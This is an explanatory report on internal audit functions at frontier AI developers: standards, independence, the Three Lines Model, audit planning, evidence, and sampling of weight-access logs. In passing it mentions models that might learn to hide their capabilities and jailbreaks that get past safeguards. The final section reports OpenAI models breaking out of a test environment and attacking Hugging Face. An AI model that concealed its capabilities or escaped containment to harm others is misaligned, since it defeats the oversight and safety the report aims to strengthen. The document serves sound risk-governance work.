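# Internal audit in frontier AI companies: its purpose, its scope and how it differs from external evaluation

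## What internal audit is and where it sits in a company

An internal audit function is a team inside a company that checks whether the company's risk management works. It reports to the board of directors and is independent of the executives whose work it checks. In most companies that have one, it usually checks payment approvals, fraud, data security and compliance with the law. In recent years, a few researchers have argued that the companies building the most advanced AI should have such a team check how they manage the risk that one of their models causes a catastrophe or helps somebody cause one. Six companies have since accepted an internal checking team alongside an external auditor in the White House accord, a voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026.

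### The companies, the risks and the controls

Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, defines a frontier AI developer as any organisation that develops frontier AI models. These are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing models across a wide variety of tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the usual examples of such developers.

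*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) groups catastrophic risks into three technical domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber capability; and models that act autonomously in harmful ways. The EU's rules use the wider term "systemic risk", which includes harm that spreads through a society or an economy. Gomez and colleagues add that races between developers and organisational failures, such as weak access controls or a flawed safety process, make all of these harms more likely. Auditors are useful here because tests of a model mostly miss organisational failures. For example, such tests won't show that dozens of employees can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without needing them for their work.

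A control is any measure meant to reduce a risk. At a frontier developer, it might be a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, a filter that blocks answers about pathogens, or a sign-off before release. Developers set out many of their controls in a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. When Schuett reviewed them, all three included commitments to pause development and deployment if safeguards fell short of what the model's capabilities required. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people who would have to call one have a strong incentive to judge the safeguards adequate. An internal auditor's job is to notice if that judgment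 is wrong and tell the board.

### The professional definition

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, sets the standards for internal auditing. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define internal auditing as an independent, objective assurance and advisory service that evaluates and improves an organisation's governance, risk management and control processes.

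Internal audit gets its power from its mandate, which is the authority, role and responsibilities that the board (or sometimes the law) grants it. The chief audit executive, who heads the function, writes the mandate into a charter, which the board approves. The charter also sets the scope. Under the IIA's rules, the scope may cover every activity, asset and employee, or the board may limit it to one part of the business or to a subject such as the financial statements. A frontier developer could therefore truthfully say it has an internal audit function even if that function has never looked at a dangerous-capability test. An outsider needs to read the charter to know what the function covers.

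Independence, in the standards, is freedom from conditions that would stop the function from doing its work without bias. It belongs to the function's position in the company. Objectivity is the matching quality in a person, an unbiased state of mind. Most of the rules on independence concern the chief audit executive's relations with the board:

- The chief audit executive reports directly to the board, though for everyday administration often to a manager as well, preferably the chief executive.
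- The board authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, and approves the audit plan and the budget.
- The two should meet without executives present at least once a year. The IIA regards quarterly meetings as leading practice.
- At least annually the chief audit executive must confirm to the board that the function is still independent, and must disclose anything that may have impaired it.

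The IIA's examples of impairments include executives withholding records, pressing auditors to change a finding, or cutting the budget until the function cannot do its job. Another example is a chief audit executive who reports administratively to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury, which the same officer runs. The equivalent at an AI company would be a head of audit who answers to the head of research and audits the research division's capability tests. Auditors also must not assess their own work, so if a chief audit executive temporarily runs another activity, an independent third party must provide the assurance over it during that time and for the following 12 months.

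These rules leave management with more control over internal audit than readers might expect from the word "independent". For instance, the board only gives input to senior management on the chief audit executive's performance review and pay. "Internal" refers more to the function's place in the company's structure than to who employs the auditors, since the IIA applies the same standards to a function hired from an outside firm.

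### The looser sense of the term

Writers on AI often use "internal audit" for any audit that a company's own staff carry out. In a well-known example, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), a team largely at Google, proposed that a dedicated group of employees check an AI product against the company's declared ethical principles during development and before launch. Social bias was one of their main concerns. They argued that outside auditors could usually only query a finished system, often after it had already hurt people, whereas employees could examine training data and intermediate models while there was still time to drop the product. The internal auditors would give their findings mainly to colleagues, meaning the product team and whoever had the power to act.

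Schuett separates the two senses. The professional function covers the organisation's risk management, provides assurance to the board and sits outside senior management's control. An in-house audit in the looser sense may have none of these features, and may examine a single model or application. Schuett also notes that some researchers class an auditor as internal if it has a contract with the company. By that definition, METR, an outside organisation that developers have commissioned to test their models, would be an internal auditor. A company that advertises "internal audits" of its models may therefore mean only a pre-launch review by its own safety staff.

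### The Three Lines Model

The Three Lines Model, which began in 2013 as the "three lines of defense", is the usual way to show where internal audit sits in a company. The IIA reworked it in 2020 and, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, replaced that version on 8 July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) explains that the 2026 version kept the core structure.

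Suppose a developer is about to release a model. The research team that trained the model and wants to release it is the first line, which does the work and owns the resulting risks. A safety team and a security team make up the second line. They bring specialist knowledge, review the dangerous-capability tests, advise on who may access the model's weights, and challenge the researchers when a result looks worrying. The internal auditors are the third line, and they check the other two. They check whether the tests ran on the version that was released, whether a safety researcher's objection reached the person making the decision, and whether the security team's access list matches the access people actually have. They report their findings to the board. The auditors take no part in the release decision, since that would make them part of management.

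A safety team may report directly to the board, and the IIA has no objection, but this does not replace internal audit. Under the IIA's 2020 text, a second-line team such as a safety team is never fully independent of management, whatever its reporting line, because its advice and challenge feed into management's decisions. A safety team that helped to choose a safeguard, for example, has a stake in that safeguard. Schuett proposes that a chief risk officer tell the board how large the risk is and that the chief audit executive tell the board how far to trust that report.

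The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision. Under its *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), the head of internal audit should tell the board if a bank's risk managers, who form the second line, disagree significantly with senior management about the level of risk and have not told the board themselves. An AI company could apply the same rule when executives overrule the safety team.

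The risk commentator Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, complains that the model's 2026 wording has made the second line so broad that almost any specialist team could qualify. His example is information security, which designs and operates controls (first line) but also monitors and challenges other people (second line). The problem is probably worse at a frontier developer, where the same safety researchers may train an AI model to refuse dangerous requests and then measure how well it refuses. The IIA had already conceded in 2020 that the lines are roles, and that one team or even one person may hold several. A board therefore learns more from asking whether the people judging a control also built it or run it than from a team's name.

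### What an assurance conclusion means

Assurance is an evidence-backed conclusion that controls are adequate and working, given to someone who has to rely on it. Under the IIA's definition, the auditor compares what is under review with established criteria, and a "finding" is a gap between the two. At a frontier developer, the obvious criteria are the commitments in its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could easily pass such an audit.

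Design adequacy is whether a control would work if people followed it, and operating effectiveness is whether people follow it and it works. Suppose a framework bars release until a test shows that the model gives no real help with building a biological weapon. If the testers' prompts are too clumsy to reveal what the model can do, the design is inadequate, however faithfully staff run the test. If the test is good but staff ran it on a version from six weeks earlier, and training continued afterwards, the control failed in operation.

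The strength of a conclusion also depends on how much checking the auditor did. For limited assurance on the two-person rule for access to model weights, an auditor might read the policy, interview the head of security and look at a handful of approvals. Accountants usually word the resulting modest conclusion in the negative, saying that nothing came to light to suggest the rule was failing. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would take a year of access logs, match a large sample against the approvals, and perhaps try to get in without a second signature. That supports a positive statement that the rule worked, but doesn't guarantee it, because a sample can miss an unauthorised copy of the weights, and one copy may be enough to defeat the rule's purpose.

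### Where the function came from and who has to have one

Gomez and colleagues date internal audit to the 1930s. The IIA was founded in 1941 and now has more than 265,000 members, according to its *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026). Raji and colleagues recount that when companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, corporate auditors kept to manual procedures and audited "around the computer". Companies built controls more thoroughly into their accounting systems only in the 1970s, after the fraud at the Equity Funding Corporation and the passage of the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, so auditors then had to examine the systems themselves. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then turned the profession's attention towards financial reporting and fraud.

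Banks face the strictest expectations for internal audit. The Basel Committee wants every bank to have a permanent internal audit function that covers every activity and has unconditional access to the bank's records, files and data. Its guidelines take effect through national law and supervisors. Internal audit is common enough in the public sector that the IIA has helped write a separate guide, *How to Implement the Global Internal Audit Standards in the Public Sector* (2025).

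Whether a listed company must have an internal audit function depends on its exchange. The New York Stock Exchange requires one and gives newly listed companies a year to set it up. In August 2026 it proposed extending that to five years, according to *IPOs* (2026), a note on TheCorporateCounsel.net. The change needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Goodwin's *NYSE Seeks to Extend Internal Audit Transition Period to Five Years* (2026). The exchange argued in part that companies could list on Nasdaq instead, which has no such rule. Most practitioners were unpersuaded, CFO Brew found in *NYSE proposal to push back internal audit timeline draws auditor opposition* (2026). Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff this week*. Nasdaq does not require Anthropic to have an internal audit function, though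 the company may have one anyway.

### Who else gives assurance

External evaluators test a model or its safeguards, usually around the time of release. Gomez and colleagues name METR, which looks for dangerous capabilities; Apollo Research, which looks for scheming and deception by models; and Irregular, which assesses how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, do similar work. An external auditor has the wider job of comparing a company's claims, systems and practices with stated criteria, much as an accounting firm compares financial statements with an accounting standard. Developers also hold security certificates such as ISO and SOC 2.

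Under the professional standards, the chief audit executive must coordinate with all these providers and consider relying on their work, to avoid duplication and gaps that each provider assumes another has covered. In a 2026 survey cited by the IIA, only 9% of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals reported that their organisation had a mature effort to integrate assurance. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found large gaps at frontier developers. There was little evidence that anyone was providing assurance over company-wide governance or compliance with the safety frameworks, and external providers largely did not examine the use of powerful models inside the company before release. The EU Code of Practice, the voluntary code for showing compliance with the EU AI Act, now has developers assign responsibility for assurance over their management of systemic risk, but lets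 them choose who provides it.

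## How an internal audit of catastrophic-risk controls is carried out

Auditors do much of the work of an internal audit before testing any controls. The chief audit executive decides which controls most deserve the auditors' time, and the board approves the choice. The auditors then define what counts as a pass, gather evidence, report their findings, and later check whether management has fixed the problems. The cycle usually repeats every year. Gomez and colleagues work through an example of this cycle for a frontier developer in a set of appendices, using ratings, day counts and a finding that they invented for illustration.

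### Choosing what to audit

The auditors begin by learning what the company is trying to achieve and how much risk its board will accept, mostly from strategy papers, board materials and the published safety framework. They then compile a risk register, which lists what could go wrong and rates each item by likelihood and impact. In the sample register, three risks share the top rating of 15: outsiders using a model for a catastrophic cyberattack, a state stealing the model weights, and a model helping someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A dangerous-capability test that misses an important capability is rated 10, and staff misusing an unreleased model is rated 8. Auditors should focus on the areas with the highest residual risk, which is the risk that remains after existing controls are applied.

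A mistake in the register carries through the whole cycle. The IIA therefore advises auditors to validate management's list of key risks themselves, and to rely on management's information only once they have concluded that the company's risk management works. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve AI companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine companies scored zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. Auditors who took their list of risks from one of these frameworks would probably never ask who is looking for new risks.

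The next step is the "audit universe", a full inventory of the areas that the team could audit. Gomez and colleagues build theirs by tracing how a risk would turn into harm and marking each point where a control ought to interrupt it. For the cyberattack risk, this gives five auditable areas:

- the test of the model's hacking ability
- the safety classifier, a filter that blocks dangerous outputs
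- monitoring after release
- incident response
- the process for deciding on a release

One area can matter for several risks. The company would need its incident response just as much after a theft of the weights.

Auditors then choose items from this inventory for the audit plan. The sample plan allots 100 days to the hacking test in the first quarter, 100 days to the classifier in the second and 80 days to incident response in the third. These 280 days are about a year and a quarter of one person's work, and they cover three of the five areas for one of the five risks. The sample is only an extract from a plan, but it suggests how much a small team would have to leave out.

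Under the IIA's standards, the chief audit executive must explain to the board and senior management why any high-risk area is missing from the audit plan, and how limited resources have reduced coverage. The IIA also suggests listing the audits the team would have done next with more resources, which can help the board notice if it is underfunding internal audit.

The IIA requires a new risk assessment at least once a year. Gomez and colleagues think a frontier developer needs, at minimum, an annual audit plan that is updated periodically during the year. They point to how quickly one risk changed at Anthropic. In August 2025, the company reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks they carried out with its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. Updating a plan takes few resources compared with doing more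 audits, because it mainly requires the chief audit executive's time.

### Auditing the model, the systems around it and the people in charge

Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. A model-level audit covers the model's behaviour, a system-level audit covers the technical and organisational systems around the model, and a governance-level audit covers the people and committees that make decisions. They estimate that the cost of an audit, the disruption to releases and the speed at which findings become outdated are all high at the model level, medium at the system level and low at the governance level.

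In a model-level audit, the auditors check whether the dangerous-capability tests reflect what the model can really do, and whether its refusals and classifiers hold up when somebody tries to get round them. The main advantage of this level is that the auditors examine the source of the danger directly. However, a reassuring result soon goes out of date, because people keep finding new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and the company keeps changing the model. The work also requires scarce AI specialists and may delay a release while they repeat a test. Many developers already commission outside tests around release, so some of the necessary arrangements exist. Even a perfect audit at this level would not show the board whether somebody could steal the weights.

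System-level audits cover access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response, and auditors can borrow most of the methods from ordinary IT and cybersecurity auditing. They can check the controls in live operation, for example by finding out whether an alert reaches someone who can act on it. They might learn that the company would notice a jailbreak within an hour, but they wouldn't learn how often jailbreaks succeed or whether the company should have released the model.

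Governance-level auditors mostly read documents and interview people to find out who can approve a release, what information reached that person, and what happened to any objections. The main danger is that good paperwork hides bad controls. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

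They also expect governance findings to stay valid the longest, because decision rights and oversight structures rarely change. This may be too optimistic for a frontier developer. The same paper notes that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and growth like that tends to bring new departments and reporting lines.

An audit that combines the levels costs the most in total, but it can find failures that auditing each level separately would miss. For a recent release, the auditors could check cryptographically that the deployed model is identical to the one the safety staff tested. They could then check that monitoring was running on the release date and that the test results reached the people who approved the release.

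### How often to audit

Across industries, auditors typically review high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. Staff can plan around an annual audit and manage the extra work. But Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so a company might release three more models before auditors returned to a model's safeguards a year later. Annual audits therefore suit governance and the more stable systems.

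Auditing the same area every three or six months would keep the findings more current, but it is rare even in high-risk industries because a formal audit often takes several weeks to prepare, carry out and report. Each round also means more interviews and document requests for the safety and security staff, whose time the company can least spare. Schuett lists added friction among the main limitations of internal audit, and it would do the most harm in these teams. Gomez and colleagues would reserve audits this frequent for the highest-risk areas and for the period after a serious event, such as a safety incident or an unexpected jump in capability.

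An ad hoc review is a one-off response to something the audit plan didn't cover, such as a release without the required sign-off. A rapid review of this kind takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. It also tends to add work for people already dealing with the incident, and it takes the auditors away from their planned work.

In continuous auditing, software checks the controls as new records come in. Once it is running, this method disturbs staff the least, since nobody has to ask them for logs. But the company has to build and maintain the software and protect the large amount of sensitive data that passes through it, and somebody has to check that it works. The software is also limited to what a program can recognise, so it can report a missing approval within minutes but will have trouble telling whether an approver read the request.

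These options work best in combination. A developer could audit governance once a year, re-audit the model's safeguards after each big jump in capability, and use software to monitor the access logs continuously.

### The safety framework as the yardstick

The commitments in the company's safety framework are the obvious audit criteria, but most frameworks are worded too loosely to test directly. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to handle this problem. The paper is addressed to outside reviewers, but internal auditors face the same difficulty.

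The method that takes the least work is to grade each commitment as written, for example as "compliant", "partially compliant" or "noncompliant". Outsiders can then match the results to the published framework, but the grades depend heavily on how the auditor interprets each sentence.

A more demanding way is to break each commitment down into controls that an auditor can mark yes or no. Homewood and colleagues take the objective that a model's safety case should remain accurate after release. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.) They list five controls for it:

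- two named people monitor the safety case
- the on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback
- staff review the threat model every quarter
- staff meet to check the safety case after each release

A company could meet all five criteria and still have an inaccurate safety case if the two monitors had misunderstood how attackers work. So a careful auditor would also check a few of the safety case's claims against the evidence.

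Auditors can also grade how mature a process is on a five-level scale. Suppose a company promises in its framework to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capability levels. At level one, the company does little or no forecasting. At level three, which is often the target, it has a fully described process, follows it consistently and uses the forecasts in its decisions. The scale gives the company a direction for improvement, but it takes a lot of work to create.

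Auditors cannot use any of these methods to test compliance with a commitment that rules nothing out. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. For example, a company that says only that it "may" consult outside experts meets that commitment whether or not it consults any.

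Small changes in wording can change the result of an audit. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind said it would update its safety cases through adversarial testing and revised threat models. In version 3.0, it says it may update them if monitoring after release shows a need. A safety case left untouched for a year would probably have breached the older version, but may well comply with the newer one. Between February and August 2025, xAI similarly replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

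A framework can also be clear but too weak. Scores in the study ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would still have scored only 54%. The scores measure documents against a strict benchmark from much older industries, and a company's practices may be better or worse than its documents suggest.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its acceptable level of risk in terms an outsider could verify. Without such a definition, an auditor can't show that the remaining risk is too high. While Stelling and colleagues were writing, Anthropic removed from its framework the commitment to pause unilaterally, and publicly explained its reasons at length. An auditor who checks only compliance with the new version would have no breach to report if Anthropic carried on where the old version required a pause.

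It helps to distinguish compliance findings from adequacy findings. A compliance finding is that the company didn't do what its framework requires. An adequacy finding is that the framework, or the way the company carries it out, isn't good enough to control the risk. Suppose a framework requires two approvals for access to model weights. If some accesses had only one approval, that is a compliance finding. If every access had two, but engineers can choose their friends as approvers, the company has complied with the rule and the auditors should report an adequacy finding. Management can usually fix a compliance problem by getting people to follow the rule, whereas fixing an adequacy problem means changing the rule, and perhaps admitting that earlier models were released under a poor one.

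The professional standards require internal auditors to check more than compliance. They must also judge whether the board and senior management have set adequate criteria and, if not, identify better ones in discussion with them. These can come from laws, industry benchmarks or other companies' practices, so an auditor could cite a competitor's stricter framework. The discussion is the weak point, because the executives who wrote a lenient framework may well prefer to keep it, in which case the auditor needs the board's support.

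### What the auditors need to see

Once they have their criteria, the auditors write a work programme that sets out each task, the method and who will do it. During fieldwork, they usually check first whether a control is well designed, then test the important ones in operation. Under the IIA's standards, the evidence has to be sufficient for another competent person to repeat the work and reach the same conclusion. Evidence is more reliable if the auditors obtained it themselves than if the team under audit provided it.

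Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds, and Gomez and colleagues work out what an internal auditor loses without each of them.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What auditors can still conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, governance policies | Little about governance, and they may plan the wrong audits |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, test methods | Whether the policies have sensible aims, but not whether the controls could achieve them |
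| Operational | Staff interviews, incident records, walkthroughs | Whether the controls look well designed, but not whether people follow them |
| Technical | System logs, test results, model weights | Much the same about governance, less about the systems, and nothing firm about the model |

Structural evidence is the easiest to share, since much of it is public or nearly so. Procedural documents are more sensitive because they could help an attacker bypass the safeguards they describe. They can still support a useful conclusion on their own. METR, for example, did not have access to the weights when it reviewed OpenAI's method for testing one of its open-weight models.

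Companies are more likely to underrate operational evidence than any other kind. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits of actual operations found that people systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Auditors who had read only the manuals would have missed this. In interviews, staff may hold back because they fear retaliation or think that speaking up won't change anything. Homewood and colleagues warn that some may also move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

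Technical evidence is the hardest to share safely, because any auditor who can open the weights could leak them. Gomez and colleagues suggest that general auditors work with policies and governance documents on the normal company systems, while a few technical specialists examine weights and test logs in a "clean room", a closed computing environment that has no outside network, clipboard or way to export files and records everything they do. For the most sensitive material, the specialists would have to work in a secure room at the company's headquarters.

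If management still refuses access, the auditors must try to resolve the matter with management and then take it to the board. They must also explain the limitation in their final report and decide whether the missing evidence is itself a finding. They shouldn't quietly give the same conclusion on weaker evidence. Without the access logs, for example, they can give only limited assurance on the two-approval rule.

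### A worked example: two approvals for every access

Suppose every access to the model weights needs two approvals, and the auditors have the logs for last year, when staff accessed the weights 20,000 times. The auditors draw a random sample of the records and check that each access had both approvals.

If p is the share of all accesses that broke the rule, one randomly chosen record is clean with probability 1 − p, and n records are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If 5% of accesses had broken the rule, a sample of 59 would be clean with probability 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, and a higher breach rate would make a clean sample even less likely. Auditors who find no breaches in a sample of 59 can therefore state with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below 5%.

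For any other breach rate p, auditors use the smallest sample size n for which (1 − p)^n is at most 0.05, which is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. For small p, n is about 3/p, so ruling out a breach rate ten times smaller takes about ten times as many records.

| Clean records in the sample | Breach rate, with 95% confidence | Breaches that this would still allow among 20,000 accesses | Chance that the sample includes the breach if there is only one |
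|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Below 5% | Up to 999 | 0.3% |
| 299 | Below 1% | Up to 199 | 1.5% |
| 2,995 | Below 0.1% | Up to 19 | 15% |

(The formula treats the 20,000 records as an unlimited supply. This makes it slightly too cautious in the last row, where the sample is a sizeable part of the whole.)

These figures hold only if the sample contains no breaches. If one of the 59 records is a breach, the auditors can no longer claim a breach rate below 5%. To allow for one breach, they would have needed to plan for a sample of 93 records.

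This is good enough for many ordinary controls. The IIA suggests that "satisfactory" could mean that a certain percentage of transactions followed the procedure, and a company can tolerate a 1% error rate in its expense claims. The same rate of unauthorised access to its weights would be unacceptable, because it would mean 200 unauthorised accesses a year. If only one access in the year is a theft, a sample of 299 will almost certainly miss it, as the last column shows. The auditors would have to check 19,000 of the 20,000 records to have a 95% chance of including it.

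Auditors might as well check every log entry rather than a sample. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) encourages them to use software that tests a whole population, and a program can quickly match 20,000 entries with their approvals. Sampling is still useful for questions that need human judgment, such as whether an engineer had a good reason to open a file.

Even a full check covers only the accesses that left a record, and a competent thief would try to avoid the log. Auditors can reduce this problem by comparing the approval log with an independent source, such as the storage system's record of who opened which file. The calculation also assumes that the auditors can recognise a breach in the log. A thief could instead use a colleague's account to supply the second approval, and the record would then look normal.

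When a population is small, auditors should check all of it from the start. A developer with one major release every 110 days has three or four a year, so sampling would save almost no work and might skip the only release that went wrong. A full check shows what happened in those releases, but it is weak evidence about the next one. If the auditors treat four clean releases as independent draws from a process with failure rate p, solving (1 − p)^4 = 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 53%, so the results are compatible with a process that fails about half the time.

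Since past records provide so little evidence about rare failures, auditors also have to test how the control works under stress. They often start with a walkthrough, following one request from the engineer who makes it, through both approvers, to the log entry, and asking each person what they actually check. They might discover that one approver gets sixty requests a day and accepts them all, or that there is an undocumented emergency route.

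Auditors can also use fault injection, which means deliberately trying to make the control fail. They could request access with only one approval, use the same person's approval twice, present an expired approval, or switch off the approval service and check whether access is still refused. They can use a dummy file in place of the real weights. If any attempt succeeds, the control has a flaw, even if the sampled records showed no problems. A failed attempt shows only that the control blocked that method at the time of the test. But software usually handles identical requests the same way, so auditors can learn more from trying each method once than from thousands of records of ordinary, compliant use.

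Auditors should also test the monitoring system. If it has reported no unauthorised access in two years, there may have been none, or the system may be broken. The auditors can stage an unauthorised access and time how long it takes somebody to notice and cut it off. The people who respond to alarms shouldn't know about the test in advance, or they will probably respond faster than usual. Gomez and colleagues also suggest investigating near misses, where the company detected and blocked a real attack, because these show how attackers behave and how well the controls worked.

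Auditors can only inject the faults they think of, and they can't attach a confidence level to the result as they can with a random sample. But for a control that must almost never fail, a handful of well-chosen attacks is probably more useful than a precise statement that breaches are below 1%.

### Findings, management's response and follow-up

Suppose the auditors found no problems in the sample, but one of their attempts succeeded because an emergency account for on-call engineers opens the weights with a single approval. A well-written finding states the rule, what the auditors found, why it happened and what could follow. Here, engineers might have created the account during an outage and forgotten to remove it, and one engineer who was dishonest or whose account was hacked could now copy the weights. This is a compliance finding if the framework requires two approvals without exception,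 and an adequacy finding if the framework allows emergency exceptions without limits.

Gomez and colleagues give a sample finding that is less dramatic but probably more typical. In it, a company's incident logs didn't contain enough of the users' conversations for investigators to work out what had gone wrong, because the company had deleted key data under its normal retention rules before the investigation began. The auditors rate this as a medium risk and recommend keeping flagged sessions longer, such as for 90 days. Management gives a due date, and the finding names the team responsible.

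The auditors then sum up the whole audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services*, a practice guide from 2025, gives a common scale of "satisfactory", "needs improvement" and "unsatisfactory". It warns against simply counting findings, since one major security vulnerability may outweigh many minor issues. In the example, the conclusion on this control should be "unsatisfactory" despite the 299 clean records, because an emergency account lets one person take the weights.

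Management is responsible for repairing the control. The auditors may recommend a solution, but if they designed the new emergency procedure, they would later have to audit their own work. If managers dispute a finding and the two sides can't agree, each can attach a statement to the report so that the board sees both.

When management reports that it has closed the emergency account, the auditors need to confirm it. For a serious finding, they should repeat the original attack rather than accept an emailed assurance. If the problem isn't fixed by the due date, they must get an explanation, and the chief audit executive has to judge whether management has in effect accepted more risk than the company's limits allow. A chief audit executive who thinks so must raise it with senior management and, if that doesn't settle it, with the board. The board may still decide to keep the account, and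 the auditors have no power to close it.

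## The case for internal audit: an independent account for the board

A company's directors are legally responsible for overseeing its risks, but most serve only part-time. They rely on executives for information, and the executives may tell the board what it wants to hear. Schuett describes this as a principal-agent problem. The board (the principal) answers for risks that the executives (the agents) manage and understand far better. Internal auditors can narrow this information gap by giving the board an account that the executives didn't write.

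Suppose the chief risk officer reports that a new model gives no real help with building a biological weapon. A director with a background in finance can't tell whether the tests behind that statement were any good. The chief audit executive might add that the testers had four days, used an early version of the model and never consulted a virologist, so the board shouldn't put much weight on the result yet. The auditors can report this without knowing whether the model is dangerous, as long as they know what good testing looks like and what the testers did.

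The boards of frontier developers need such information to make decisions. When Schuett was writing, OpenAI's board could overrule senior management on some safety decisions, and Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU Code of Practice also requires developers to report to the board, or an equivalent body, on how well their systemic-risk processes work. But the information may still not reach the board. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 25% for its system of reporting risk to senior management and the board, because its framework provides for sharing the results of capability assessments only with the executives who run AI governance.

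### The problems Schuett wants to solve

Schuett's argument starts from five problems with governing frontier AI:

- Models can gain dangerous capabilities that nobody predicted, and people sometimes discover these long after release.
- Developers can't reliably stop a released model from causing harm. Users find jailbreaks, and a little extra training can remove the safeguards.
- Models spread quickly. Other developers often reproduce a popular model within a year or two, some companies publish their weights, and thieves may steal the rest.
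- The risks are hard to assess, because many have never occurred and there is little history to estimate from.
- Developers mostly ignore the best practices in risk governance that other industries follow.

Internal auditors can do little about the first three directly. They can check that a company keeps testing its models after release, but they can't make capabilities predictable or jailbreaks impossible. They can help much more with the last two, because those weaknesses are in the company's own methods and decisions. Schuett argues only that internal audit could address some of the problems.

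His evidence for the fifth problem was that, judging by public information, no frontier developer seemed to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit function. This may have changed a little, as Microsoft says in its framework that the document is subject to "independent internal audit". Stelling and colleagues gave it half marks for this because they couldn't tell whether the auditors assess how well the controls on frontier AI work or only whether staff follow the procedure.

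### Finding practices that don't work

Schuett expects the most direct benefit of internal audit to be finding flaws in how a company manages risk, starting with its model evaluations. A company may not test for some capability. To catch this, auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and ask industry bodies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, what other developers test for. Laboratory results may also not carry over to real use. Schuett suggests that auditors try to predict later test results from earlier ones, which would help decision-makers judge how far to trust the results.

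Two further weaknesses are harder to audit. During training, the people who evaluate a model are often the people who built it, and they may play down a worrying result without realising it. Most tests also measure only a model's behaviour, so their results could be misleading if a model learned to hide what it can do. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for such deception themselves. Schuett compares this to the work of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose job is to show how the company's own alignment methods could fail.

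Any competent auditor could learn to review how a company selects its tests, but testing models for deception is research, and a team that did much of it would start to resemble a second safety team. Schuett also wants auditors to oversee discussions of evaluation results and challenge biased interpretations, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against auditing one's own work. They could instead attend as observers and tell the board whether anyone challenged the results.

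Schuett proposes that auditors test security by hiring an outside red team, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses. He also proposes that they check the safety framework by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents to find out whether people take the commitments seriously or treat them as a formality.

### The OpenAI board in 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. According to Schuett, the directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information and even lied to them. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

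Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) describes one of the episodes behind this distrust. Altman told the board that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three contested enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. An internal auditor would make this kind of check routinely, so the board wouldn't have to depend on one director being suspicious enough to ask.

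Internal audit might not have prevented the crisis, and Schuett concedes that it is hard to tell what, if anything, it would have changed. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because trust had broken down, not out of concern about product safety. The directors lost the struggle because the staff and Microsoft sided with Altman, and an audit report would not have given them more power over either, though it might have given them something specific to cite when staff demanded an explanation.

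### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with several other organisations. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by Business Standard. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures afterwards.

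An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report.

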